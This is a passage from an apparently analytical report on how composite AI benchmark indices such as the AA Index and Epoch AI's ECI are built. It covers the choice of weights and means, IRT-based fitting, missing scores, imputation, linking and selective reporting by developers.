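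Moving 5% of the weight from one benchmark to another can reverse a one-point lead only if the leader's margin on the first benchmark is more than 20 points larger than its margin on the second. This is quite possible, for example if the leader is 11 points ahead on the first and 11 behind on the second. At the launch of version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and Gemini 4 Argon 50, so the order of the first two could easily depend on the weights. Reversing Claude Opus 5.5's 8-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon in the same way would require a difference of more than 160 points, which is hardly plausible.

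### Should a strength offset a weakness?

A weighted average lets a model make up for any weakness with a large enough strength elsewhere. A geometric mean makes this harder. It multiplies the scores, each raised to the power of its weight:

C = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ.

Raschka's (2026) gallery of model architectures lists category scores on the AA Index. Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general. An imaginary model that scores 25 in all four categories would have both an ordinary average and a geometric mean of 25. Mistral Large 4 has a higher average, about 26, but a lower geometric mean, 23.7, because of its low scores in coding and science.

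The two methods also reward different improvements. With the ordinary average, an extra point in any category raises Mistral Large 4's total by 0.25. With the geometric mean, an extra point in science raises it by about 0.46 and an extra point in knowledge work by 0.15. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) likewise notes that a country has more reason to work on its weakest areas under a geometric mean.

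Whether to penalize uneven scores depends on how the index will be used. A company that can send its coding to one model and its science to another has little reason to do so, but someone who wants one assistant for everything does have a reason. The geometric mean also has a drawback, since a single zero makes the whole index zero. An Elo rating of 500 or below on AA-Briefcase counts as zero, so a geometric mean of the nine evaluations would give every model at that level a zero, however good it was at coding.

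In some tasks, the AA Index doesn't let strengths offset weaknesses. A model gets no credit for a software change that fails one essential check, or for an answer about a long document that misses one criterion. Across benchmarks, however, a high score on one can offset a low score on another without limit. If a user thinks no amount of coding skill could make up for a weakness in some other ability, the OECD advises against both kinds of mean. The simplest alternative is to set a minimum score for that ability and report it separately.

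### Percentages, standard scores or ranks

Before averaging, a builder can leave the scores as percentages, standardize them or replace them with ranks. Percentages are easy to understand, and one model's score doesn't change when another model is added. But the benchmark with the widest spread dominates the average, as in the example of 94% and 6%.

Standardizing removes that problem. The builder subtracts each benchmark's average score and divides by its standard deviation, so that every benchmark has the same spread. In the example, each raw point on the second benchmark would then count four times as much as a point on the first. This is an improvement if the small spread reflects real differences in ability, but on a saturated benchmark it mostly magnifies noise. Standardized scores also depend on which models are in the data, so adding weak models changes every model's score.

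Extreme scores don't distort an average of ranks, but a lead of one point counts the same as a lead of forty. Adding a model can also reverse the order of two others. Suppose A beats B on three of five benchmarks and B beats A on the other two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A is ahead. Then a third model, C, is added. It comes last on the three benchmarks that A won, and finishes between B and A on the other two. A's ranks become 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3, which average 1.8, while B still averages 1.6. B is now ahead, although neither model's scores have changed. This happens because the difference between two models' ranks depends on how many others finish between them, and C did so only on the benchmarks that B won. A developer could exploit this by releasing extra versions of its models. Even if no one does so deliberately, a leaderboard that lists every effort setting separately has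 many entries that can change the order of other models.

Elo ratings also depend on the other models in the comparison. To keep old scores stable, Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the index. Raschka points out that the published rating can keep changing, so a reader who calculates the total from current figures may not get the official one.

### Publishing a range of ranks

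The standard remedy for arbitrary weights is to try many of them. The OECD recommends an uncertainty analysis, which traces how a builder's choices affect the results, and a sensitivity analysis, which shows which choices matter most. To test the weights, an auditor would choose a plausible range for each one, draw thousands of sets that add up to 100%, and recompute the ranking for each set. The published table would then give each model's range of ranks, such as "first to third", next to its score.

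For models A and B above, suppose each category can have anywhere from 20% to 30% of the weight. A's score then ranges from 3 points below B's to half a point above it, so both models should appear as "first or second". If the auditor instead allows every possible split, A leads in 37.5% of them. These include splits nobody would defend, such as 90% for general knowledge, so the auditor needs to publish the allowed range and the reason for it. If one model beats another in every category, it stays ahead under any set of positive category weights, so the auditor doesn't need a simulation.

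Varying only the weights would miss other choices that matter as much. The OECD also lists the selection of components, how scores are put on a common scale and the type of average. An auditor of the AA Index could drop each benchmark in turn, standardize the scores and switch to a geometric mean, and see which models keep their ranks.

### The case for equal weights

Most composite indicators weight their components equally, according to the OECD. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and a publisher that has committed to equal weights cannot adjust them after seeing which model wins. When benchmarks correlate strongly, equal weights also produce nearly the same index as more elaborate ones. If the nine evaluations in the AA Index had the same spread and every pair correlated at 0.79, an equally weighted index would correlate with the current one at 0.998.

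The weights would still matter at the top of the ranking. If index scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the two versions of the index correlate at 0.998, a model's score typically differs by about 0.9 points between them, nearly as much as the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If the benchmarks correlated at only 0.2, the typical difference would be about 3 points.

Equal weighting also requires a choice between weighting benchmarks equally and weighting categories equally. Nine equally weighted benchmarks would give knowledge work 33% of the index, because it has three of them, while four equally weighted categories give it 25%. A publisher can therefore change the result without changing the weighting rule, by splitting a benchmark in two or moving it to another category. The OECD warns that equal weights may hide the lack of any real basis for the choice of weights.

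The defense is weakest when raising one part's score tends to lower another's, as with tests of refusal and over-refusal. With equal weights, a model that answers every request scores 0 on the first and 100 on the second, for an average of 50. A model that refuses everything also averages 50. Equal weights here imply that helping with a harmful request is as bad as turning down a harmless one, and few people would choose that if they had to set the weights deliberately.

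## Letting a statistical model set the weights

Epoch AI gets the ECI's benchmark weights by fitting a statistical model to all the scores it has, rather than choosing them by hand. This avoids arguments over whether, for example, science should count for a quarter of the total. But some benchmarks still have far more influence than others, and readers have to work out the weights themselves because no table lists them.

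### The curve behind the score

The ECI takes its central formula from IRT. Each AI model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, on the same scale, and a slope α. The expected score is

μ = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point.

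Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The table also shows the expected scores at 174, the record that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
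| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Expected score at ECI 174 | 91% | 99.8% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The values in the last row, 35 and 13, are 2.77 divided by each slope, because under the formula α(C − D) must rise by 2.77 to go from 20% to 80%.

The curve can also be used to estimate ECI from a benchmark score. A score of 72% on ARC-AGI corresponds to an ECI of about 150, while the same score on WeirdML corresponds to about 157. If an AI model scores 72% on both and the two benchmarks are equally noisy, the best estimate is about 151. This is much closer to the ARC-AGI figure because ARC-AGI has the steeper curve and therefore counts for more.

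### Fitting everything at once

Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, because estimating the capabilities requires knowing the difficulties, and vice versa.

Epoch first selects the AI models that have at least four scores between 10% and 90% after the correction for guessing and known errors. It keeps all of these models' scores, including perfect ones. It then clips the scores, replacing anything below 0.1% with 0.1% and anything above 99.9% with 99.9%.

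The model also needs a rule for how far real scores stray from the curve. Epoch uses a beta distribution, which only covers values between 0 and 1, and sets its mean to the expected score μ. Each benchmark has its own noise level *s*, the standard deviation of its scores when the expected score is 50%. At other expected scores, the standard deviation is 2s√(μ(1 − μ)). A benchmark with a noise level of 10 points therefore has a standard deviation of about 4.4 points at an expected score of 95%.

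A Bayesian model also needs priors, which describe what values are plausible before anyone looks at the data. Epoch's priors for capability and difficulty are wide and flat, so those estimates depend almost entirely on the benchmark scores. Epoch estimates from the data how much slopes and noise levels typically vary between benchmarks. A benchmark with few scores then gets a slope close to the typical one unless its results clearly support a different one. Epoch makes no assumptions about how capability relates to release date, developer or computing power, so an upward trend in the ECI over time is not built into the method.

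The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch settles the scale during the fit by requiring the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to multiply to one, then converts the results to the published ECI scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 anchor the published scale, so their scores are fixed and have no uncertainty. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

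The computer then draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels, drawing more plausible sets more often. An AI model's published ECI is its average capability across these draws. The 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the drawn capabilities. If the statistical model is right, there is a 90% chance that the AI model's capability lies inside the interval.

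The draws also allow a direct comparison of two AI models, by counting how often one has a higher capability than the other. This is better than checking whether their intervals overlap. If both models were tested on the same benchmarks, an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty moves both capability estimates in the same direction, so the difference between them can be more certain than either estimate.

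### What changed in 2026

Epoch switched to this method in November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between models as the reasons for the change.

The original method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the same S-shaped curve but fitted it by least squares. The method chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a penalty on extreme values. It fitted 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, usually within seconds. To calculate error bars, Ho and colleagues moved one capability away from its best value until the measure of misfit had risen by 5%. This shows how tightly the data constrain an estimate, but the 5% is a convention, and the resulting range has no stated probability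 of containing the true value.

The switch from least squares to the Bayesian version also changed how much each score counts. Least squares penalizes a five-point error equally on every benchmark and at every score level. The Bayesian version penalizes the same error less on noisy benchmarks and more near 0% and 100%.

### Working out the hidden weights

A benchmark is useful for estimating capability if its score changes a lot when capability changes, and if little else affects the score. Statisticians combine the two in a quantity called information. When *C* rises by one point, the expected score rises by about αμ(1 − μ). Squaring this and dividing by the variance of the noise, 4s²μ(1 − μ), gives

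information ≈ α²μ(1 − μ) / (4s²).

Each benchmark's weight in estimating one AI model's capability is roughly proportional to this number. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally noisy and the model's expected score on both is 50%, ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much, because 0.21² is about seven times 0.08². With noise of 10 percentage points, ARC-AGI alone would estimate the model's ECI with a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 5 points for WeirdML alone.

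The weights also differ from one AI model to the next. A benchmark counts about a fifth as much for a model expected to score 95% on it as for one expected to score 50%. Epoch AI's claim that performance on harder benchmarks is more informative about general capability is true only for strong models. For a weak model that would score about 1% on a hard test, an easier test is more informative.

The formula is approximate because it uses the mean and spread of the beta distribution but not its shape, which matters a great deal near 100%. The next table shows how much a score counts compared with a score on the same benchmark at an expected 50%. The last column assumes noise of 10 points.

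| Expected score | Least squares (2025) | Approximate formula | Full beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13% | 36% | 42% |
| 95% | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 4% | 17% |

Under least squares, a nearly saturated benchmark had almost no influence on a strong model's score. In the Bayesian version it still has some influence, because the beta distribution uses the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, 99% and 99.9% are about as far apart as 91% and 99%.

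This makes the treatment of perfect scores important. The log-odds of a 100% score are infinite, and Epoch in effect chooses a finite value by clipping the score to 99.9%. Suppose an AI model gets a perfect score on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and difficulty, and noise of 10 points. From that score alone, the best estimate of its ECI is about 166. Clipping at 99% would lower the estimate by about 4 points, and clipping at 99.99% would raise it by about 2. A model's other scores dilute the effect, but the strongest models have the most scores near 100%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reported this kind of sensitivity within two weeks of the switch. An obvious fix would be to treat a perfect score as "at least 99.9%" instead of exactly 99.9%.

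### What makes a benchmark count

Epoch AI describes the ECI as "giving more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal". In the formula, signal means a steep slope and low noise, which have little to do with whether the benchmark tests something important.

According to Ho and colleagues, a benchmark's slope reflects how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, AI models go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a few ECI points, and the slope is steep. If the tasks range from easy to very hard, the slope is shallow. Two equally good tests of the same skill could therefore have very different weights because one covers a narrower range of difficulty. A slope could also be steep because every developer started training for the benchmark at about the same time.

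The noise level is a bigger concern for validity because it covers everything that moves scores off the common curve, including real skills that some AI models have and others lack. In the 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the fit predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that the two companies were optimizing for different things. In the Bayesian version, departures like these raise a benchmark's estimated noise and so lower its weight. A benchmark with noise of 15 points counts a ninth as much as one with the same slope and noise of 5 points.

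The benchmarks that agree best with the common trend therefore have the most influence on it. This is reasonable on a reflective reading, where the index measures a general ability underlying the scores, since scores that depend on special skills are poor evidence of that ability. It is much harder to defend if users want the index to cover the skills they care about. A cybersecurity test might get a low weight because some developers work hard on cybersecurity and others don't, even though a government would want to know about that difference.

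An auditor could show the weights by calculating how much of the information behind each AI model's score comes from each benchmark, and publishing those shares next to the score. A cruder check is to remove one benchmark, refit the statistical model and see which scores change.

### Counting the same thing twice

The fit assumes that an AI model's errors on different benchmarks are independent once its capability is known, so if two benchmarks are near-duplicates, it counts their shared skill twice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that, in an extreme case, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though no AI model had answered any new questions.

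Duplication also makes the credible intervals too narrow. Suppose two benchmarks each estimate an AI model's ECI with a standard error of 5 points. If their errors are independent, the average of the two estimates has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the errors correlate at 0.8, it is 4.7 points. A fit that assumes independence would then report a 90% interval of about ±5.8 points when it should be about ±7.8.

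This is likely in practice. At least four of the 38 benchmarks in the 2025 data test common sense, and two test whether an AI model can operate a computer. A model tuned for computer use will probably score higher than predicted on both computer-use benchmarks. An index maker could count each group of similar benchmarks as one, or add a separate term for the skill the group shares. Ho and colleagues say that users can give more weight to benchmarks they find more reliable or relevant, but this would bring back weights set by hand.

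### Fitting single tasks instead of averages

In educational testing, IRT usually works with answers to individual questions. The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer is σ(C − D) and every task has the same slope. Every task therefore counts equally, and if two AI models attempt the same tasks, the one that solves more always gets the higher ability score.

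Two-parameter IRT gives each task its own slope, so a model's estimated ability depends on which tasks it solves. For example, three tasks might all have a difficulty of zero but slopes of 2, 1 and 0.5. If model A solves the first two and model B solves the last two, both score 67%. The one-parameter model gives them equal abilities, but the two-parameter model estimates A's ability at about 1.35 and B's at about −0.19. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) warns that readers can easily misinterpret such differences.

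The ECI resembles the two-parameter model, except that its "tasks" are whole benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score because they wanted to cover a wide range of subjects and difficulties, and results on single tasks are not available for many benchmarks. CAISI fits its model to results on single tasks instead.

A benchmark's average score hides differences between its tasks. If half the tasks are easy and half are very hard, scores will rise to about 50% as models improve, stay there for a while and then rise again, so a single S-shaped curve will fit badly. Results on individual tasks would reveal this pattern. They can also expose a wrong answer key, for instance when weak AI models "solve" a task more often than strong ones. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish these results.

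Working with single tasks also solves the splitting problem, since dividing a benchmark in two leaves its tasks the same. But it implicitly gives longer benchmarks more weight. If all tasks have the same slope and are equally well matched to an AI model's ability, a benchmark with 657 tasks has about 16 times the influence of one with 40. The statistical model also still assumes independence, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption can be more doubtful for some AI benchmarks. For example, ten questions about the same document are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

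Slopes are hard to estimate for tasks that don't separate strong models from weak ones. If 70% of AI models solve a task at every ability level, its slope is close to zero, and a small change in the slope changes its estimated difficulty a lot. A slope of 0.05 would put the difficulty 17 units below the average ability, and a slope of 0.01 would put it 85 units below.

### Few test-takers and many questions

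AI evaluations often have few test-takers and many questions, whereas a school exam may have thousands of students and fifty questions. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted an IRT model to the results of only 12 AI models on 11 benchmarks. The usual methods for human tests also assume that abilities roughly follow a bell curve, but the abilities of AI models tend to cluster, with a few leading models close together and many weaker ones far behind.

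Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested whether IRT still works under these conditions. They took task characteristics and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated results under three common IRT models. Because they had set the abilities, they could compare the estimates with the true values. They tried four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions: marginal maximum likelihood, which is standard for human tests; Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws plausible values and is the method Epoch uses; variational inference, a faster approximation; and a neural network.

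The classical methods can become infeasible on large benchmarks. Faster methods can handle them, but may give unreliable rankings and task estimates when there are few AI models or when the models' abilities don't follow a bell curve. In those cases, an index maker with a large benchmark may have no method that is both feasible and reliable.

Other work supports the warning about variational inference. In simulations for *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), py-irt, a popular tool that uses variational inference, was substantially less accurate than the alternatives, although the paper was promoting a competing method. Having more AI models helps. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used variational inference on 14,042 questions and 1,000 open-weight models. When it fitted two random halves of the models separately, the estimated difficulties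 of the questions correlated at 0.992. The estimates are therefore stable, but an error that the method makes every time would appear in both halves. The 1,000 models also came from only 50 combinations of model family and size, so many were close relatives.

These results apply most directly to fits on single tasks. The ECI has 59 benchmarks rather than thousands of questions, so the slower, more careful method is still practical. The ECI's flat prior also doesn't assume a bell curve. But new benchmarks still have too little data. Ho and colleagues thought their fit probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because few AI models had done well on them yet and most scores came from the flat part of the score curve.

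### How far a good fit justifies the weights

Epoch's main defense is that the method works without anyone setting weights or difficulties by hand. Ho and colleagues compared the scores their fit predicted with the actual scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R² was 0.71, meaning the fit explained about 71% of the variation between AI models. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it was 0.81. They also found that the rankings broadly matched people's experience of using the models.

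This is impressive for a method that describes each AI model with one number. The method also sets each benchmark's influence by a published rule, whereas hand-set weights can depend on what Epoch thinks of the result. But these R² values measure how well the method matches scores that were used to fit it, and predicting new scores would be a harder test. A good fit also doesn't show that the weights suit a particular use. If most of the benchmarks tested mathematics, the method could predict their scores very well while measuring mainly mathematical ability.

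A change can barely affect the ranking of models and still alter the distances between their scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a similar fitted scale to estimate how fast the price of AI was falling at constant quality. When Zhu removed the benchmarks he had flagged for possible contamination, the ranking of models hardly changed (the two versions had a correlation of 0.998), but the estimated price trend changed by 0.49 log points a year, when the main estimate was a fall of 0.73. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI scale. That depends on the assumed curve and the choice of benchmarks, so claims about the size of a lead or the speed of progress need more support than a stable ranking.

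## Dealing with missing scores

Index makers want scores for many models on many benchmarks, but most of those scores don't exist. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gathered public results for 188 models and 316 benchmarks and found scores for only 7.6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Removing models and benchmarks with few results left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores for 23.3% of the pairs. The data behind the first version of the ECI, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, included scores for only about 19% of the pairs.

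Many models can't be compared directly. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found that 59% of model pairs in Every Eval Ever, a public collection of test results, had no benchmark in common.

### Why the table is mostly empty

Few people run old models on new tests. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks released far apart in time often have few models in common. When it looked for a set of benchmarks in which every pair shared at least five models, it ended up with fewer than 20 benchmarks.

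Cost is another reason scores are missing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) had already named cost as a cause when models were much smaller.

Developers also choose which scores to publish. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU or MATH-500, the two benchmarks where Indian models do best. Saturation is a likely explanation, since several frontier models already score above 90% on MMLU. But a developer might also leave out a benchmark to save money or avoid an unflattering comparison, and readers can't tell which from the missing score alone.

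Averaging only the scores a model has can give misleading results. If an old model scores 85% and 75% on two easy tests, and a new model scores 50% and 30% on two very hard ones, the old model leads 80% to 40% on average.

### Three kinds of missing score

Statisticians classify missing data by what makes a value likely to be missing.

- **Missing completely at random:** the chance of a gap has nothing to do with any score. For example, a server failure might wipe out a random set of test runs.
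- **Missing at random:** the chance of a gap depends only on data the analyst has. For example, an evaluator might skip a hard mathematics test for every model that scored below 20% on an easier one. The name is confusing, because these gaps follow a clear pattern.
- **Missing not at random:** the chance of a gap depends on the missing score itself, even after the analyst takes the known data into account. For example, a developer might run a test, dislike the result and leave it out of the announcement.

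Technical failures are often less random than they look. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, is missing only 1.15% of its outputs, but two of its eighteen models account for 217 of the 232 gaps.

Many statistical methods work under the first two conditions but can fail under the third. Smola (2026) uses one such method in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*. It assumes scores are missing at random, which Smola calls unlikely because a model's age, provider and popularity affect which tests it gets. We can't tell from the table of scores whether the second or third condition holds, because that would require the missing scores.

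### Five remedies

| Remedy | Assumption | Bias if the assumption fails | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every test | The evaluator can afford to test every model that matters | The index leaves out older and less popular models | List the missing models and the reasons |
| Drop incomplete models | Models with complete results resemble the others | The index describes mainly popular, recent models | Compare the ranking with one that keeps every model |
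| Impute from similar models | Every model has close peers | An unusual model looks ordinary | Hide known scores and predict them |
| Complete the table with a low-rank method | A few factors explain the scores, and known scores are typical of missing ones | Special strengths disappear, and flattering results raise the predicted ones | Run a random sample of the missing tests |
| Link through IRT | One ability explains the scores, and shared tests work the same way for every model | An error on a shared test shifts every model beyond it | Remove each shared test in turn and refit |

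Artificial Analysis runs every test itself, which avoids gaps among the models it covers. But an index can't score a model that hasn't been tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of 18,574 academic papers that evaluate AI, could use the AA Index for only 55% of them, probably because many of the papers tested models that the index doesn't cover.

Dropping models with missing scores is simple but discards most of the data. In the table compiled by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 42 models had scores on every benchmark in a set of four, but only six had scores on every benchmark in a set of thirteen. Zhu had a larger complete sample, with 96 model configurations scored on the same twelve benchmarks, because the scores came from a firm that runs its own tests.

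Even an index that keeps every model can be checked against the complete cases. *SlopBench* normally averages whatever outputs a model has, but it also rescored the models using only the writing scenarios that all eighteen had completed. Seven models changed rank, all in the middle of the ranking and within their published ranges. Because *SlopBench* has so few gaps, this result is reassuring about its own scores but is little evidence about a table that is 80% empty.

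### Predicting tests that nobody ran

Imputing a score means estimating a missing one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared several imputation methods by hiding half of each model's known scores and predicting them from the remaining data. One method predicted a model's score from the results of the most similar models. One of its better versions had a median error of about 4.7 points, but it could predict only 74% of the hidden scores because the rest had too little overlapping data.

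A low-rank method instead assumes that a small number of factors explain the whole table. Their preferred version, BenchPress, uses two. It converts percentage scores to log-odds, puts every benchmark on a common scale and predicts

score = overall average + model effect + benchmark effect + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the model's values on the two factors, and v₁ and v₂ are how strongly the benchmark depends on each. The computer holds the benchmark values fixed while it improves the model values, then does the reverse, and repeats this until the predictions fit the known scores well. The median error was 4.6 points, and the method could predict every hidden score.

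Predicted scores are accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the completed table ranked them correctly 92% of the time. Across all pairs that weren't tied, the figure was 84%. Leading models are often less than five points apart, so predicted scores are a poor way to decide which ranks first.

Errors also vary about 40-fold between models, and they grow when the data contains no similar models. The predictions are therefore least reliable for unusual models, where testing would be most informative. BenchPress can flag some of its less reliable predictions, and the fifth rated most reliable had a median error of only 1.8 points.

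To test predictions for new releases, Zeng and Papailiopoulos used only older models as training data for each of 27 models, then revealed some of the new model's scores. The typical error fell from 9.2 points with one revealed score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. However, some of that improvement comes from counting the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 25 known scores and ten are revealed, the median of all 25 errors is only the third smallest of the 15 real prediction errors.

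Smola got much worse results on an earlier version of the same data, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. One method chose five benchmarks and used them to predict the others. If its estimated correlations had been exact, it would have explained 76% of the variation in the remaining scores (an R² of 0.756). The actual R² was −0.085, which is worse than predicting each benchmark's average score. On a complete table of MMLU results, the expected and actual R² were both 0.92, so the missing scores were probably the main problem.

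The two studies' results are compatible. Smola's measure squares the errors, so a few large misses can dominate it, while a median ignores how large those misses are. Smola also predicted from at most five scores per model, rather than half of them. Large misses matter for an index that averages many predicted scores, so a small median error is not enough to show that the index is accurate.

Helm and colleagues tested the effect of sparse data using 18 tasks from the HELM benchmark study. With ten models, the average error of a low-rank method, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.139 when each model had scores on 50% of the tasks to 0.208 when each had scores on 20%, which is close to the share in real tables. Using the text of the models' answers as well as their scores reduced the error to 0.120 at 50% and 0.171 at 20%, but few developers publish the answers.

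All these error rates come from hiding known scores and predicting them. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) notes that naturally missing scores have no true value to check against. If developers hide bad results, a method could predict the published scores very well and still greatly overestimate the missing ones. To measure this error, an auditor would have to run a random sample of the missing tests.

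An index should also treat a predicted score as less certain than a measured one. *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?* (2024) estimated a range of plausible values for each missing score, which an index could use to calculate the uncertainty of its final score. Suppose a model has real scores on 5 of the ECI's 59 benchmarks and an index maker predicts the other 54. Treating all 59 as equally informative measurements would make the model's uncertainty interval about 3.4 times too narrow, because the predictions contain no new test results. Official comparisons also use imputed scores, such as the cybersecurity score in CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

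### Linking models through shared tests

IRT doesn't need to fill the gaps. It can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other results connect them. Rearranging the ECI's formula gives

capability = difficulty + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α,

where *p* is the score and α the benchmark's slope. With a slope of 0.1, a score of 50% puts a model level with the test's difficulty, and a score of 73% puts it 10 points above.

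Suppose model A took tests 1 and 2, model B took tests 2 and 3, and test 1 has a known difficulty of 130.

1. Model A scores 73% on test 1, so its capability is 140.
2. Model A scores 50% on test 2, so the difficulty of test 2 is 140.
3. Model B scores 73% on test 2, so its capability is 150.
4. Model B scores 50% on test 3, so the difficulty of test 3 is 150.

A third model that took only test 3 and scored 73% would get 160. This puts it on the same scale as model A, although the two have no test in common. The real fit estimates everything at once, but it links the models through the same overlapping results.

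The weak point is step 2, where the difficulty of test 2 depends on a single score. A favorable harness, for example, could have given model A 60% on that test instead of 50%.

| | Correct score (50%) | Inflated score (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 140 | 140 |
| Difficulty of test 2 | 140 | 136 |
| Model B | 150 | 146 |
| Difficulty of test 3 | 150 | 146 |
| Third model | 160 | 156 |

Test 2 now looks easier than it is, so everything beyond it drops by 4 points, including the other two models, even though the inflated score belongs to model A. Those two are still 10 points apart, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The formula also fits all five scores perfectly, because no other result contradicts the wrong one.

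More shared models make a link more reliable, but only if their errors are independent. If the same favorable harness inflated all their scores, the estimated difficulty would still be 4 points off. Errors can also accumulate along a chain of links. Three links with independent errors of 4 points each give a total error of about 7 points.

Zhu first fitted a set of anchor benchmarks to guard against thin links in his study of AI prices. Each anchor needed at least ten scores from before July 2024 and ten from after, and the newer models' scores had to be reasonably spread out. A saturated test can be a poor link even with many shared models, because it no longer shows how capable the newer ones are.

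*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also says that its method needs enough overlap between benchmarks. Lowering the minimum number of tests per model changed most estimates little, but gave more models implausibly high or low scores. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses linking to put different versions of the AA Index on one scale, and Anthropic's internal version of the ECI has a sparse link to public data.

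### When developers choose what to report

An IRT fit can handle many gaps that would distort a simple average. For example, if weak models skip hard tests, the fit accounts for the difficulty of the tests they did take. But it doesn't correct for gaps that arise when developers leave out the tests on which a model did worse than its overall ability would predict.

Suppose models X and Y are equally capable, and six benchmarks each have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. X scores 65%, 60%, 55%, 45%, 40% and 35%. Y gets the same six scores on different benchmarks, so both models average 50% and have an index score of 150. If X's developer publishes only its best three results and Y's developer publishes all six, X's average rises to 60% and its index score to about 154, while Y's index score stays at 150.

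The credible interval doesn't reveal the problem. If each benchmark has noise of 10 points and its difficulty is known, the 90% interval for X runs from about 150.2 to 157.9, which just excludes the true value of 150. The fit would also give X about a 92% chance of being more capable than Y. X's interval is wider than Y's because X has fewer scores, but it is centered too high. The calculation accounts for random noise in the published scores but not for how the developer chose them. Publishing more results chosen the same way could make the interval narrower without making it more accurate.

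Independent tests help a lot. If someone else ran X on the benchmark where it scored 35%, its lead would shrink from 4 points to about 1.5. This is essentially Epoch AI's answer to worries about cherry-picking. The protection depends on how many of a model's scores come from its developer, which can be hard to establish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two different figures for the share of their data that comes from developers, about half in one place and about four in five in another.

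*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for signs of both selective reporting and tuning to popular tests. It compared models' estimated capabilities on nine benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported with their estimated capabilities on ten that no major developer had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that was not statistically significant. But 0.12 units is about a fifth of a year of progress at the frontier, or roughly 3 points on the ECI scale, so the test can't rule out a bias nearly as large as the one in the example. The test also compares groups of benchmarks, so it could miss a developer that reports a popular benchmark for one model and omits it for the next. A more direct check would refit the index without any developer-reported scores and see which models' index scores fall.

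### Which models get an ECI score

The ECI includes a model only if at least four of its corrected scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the range where scores are most informative. This rule comes from Epoch AI's methodology page; the FAQ describes it more loosely as four benchmark evaluations.

The rule excludes many new models at first because few results are available. It also excludes specialist models with results from only two or three tests in their field. Some models with many results would fail too, such as a strong model with seven scores above 90% and three in the middle, or a small model that does little better than guessing. On a test with four options and no known errors, a corrected score between 0.1 and 0.9 means a raw score between 32.5% and 92.5%, so a raw score of 30% would not count toward the four.

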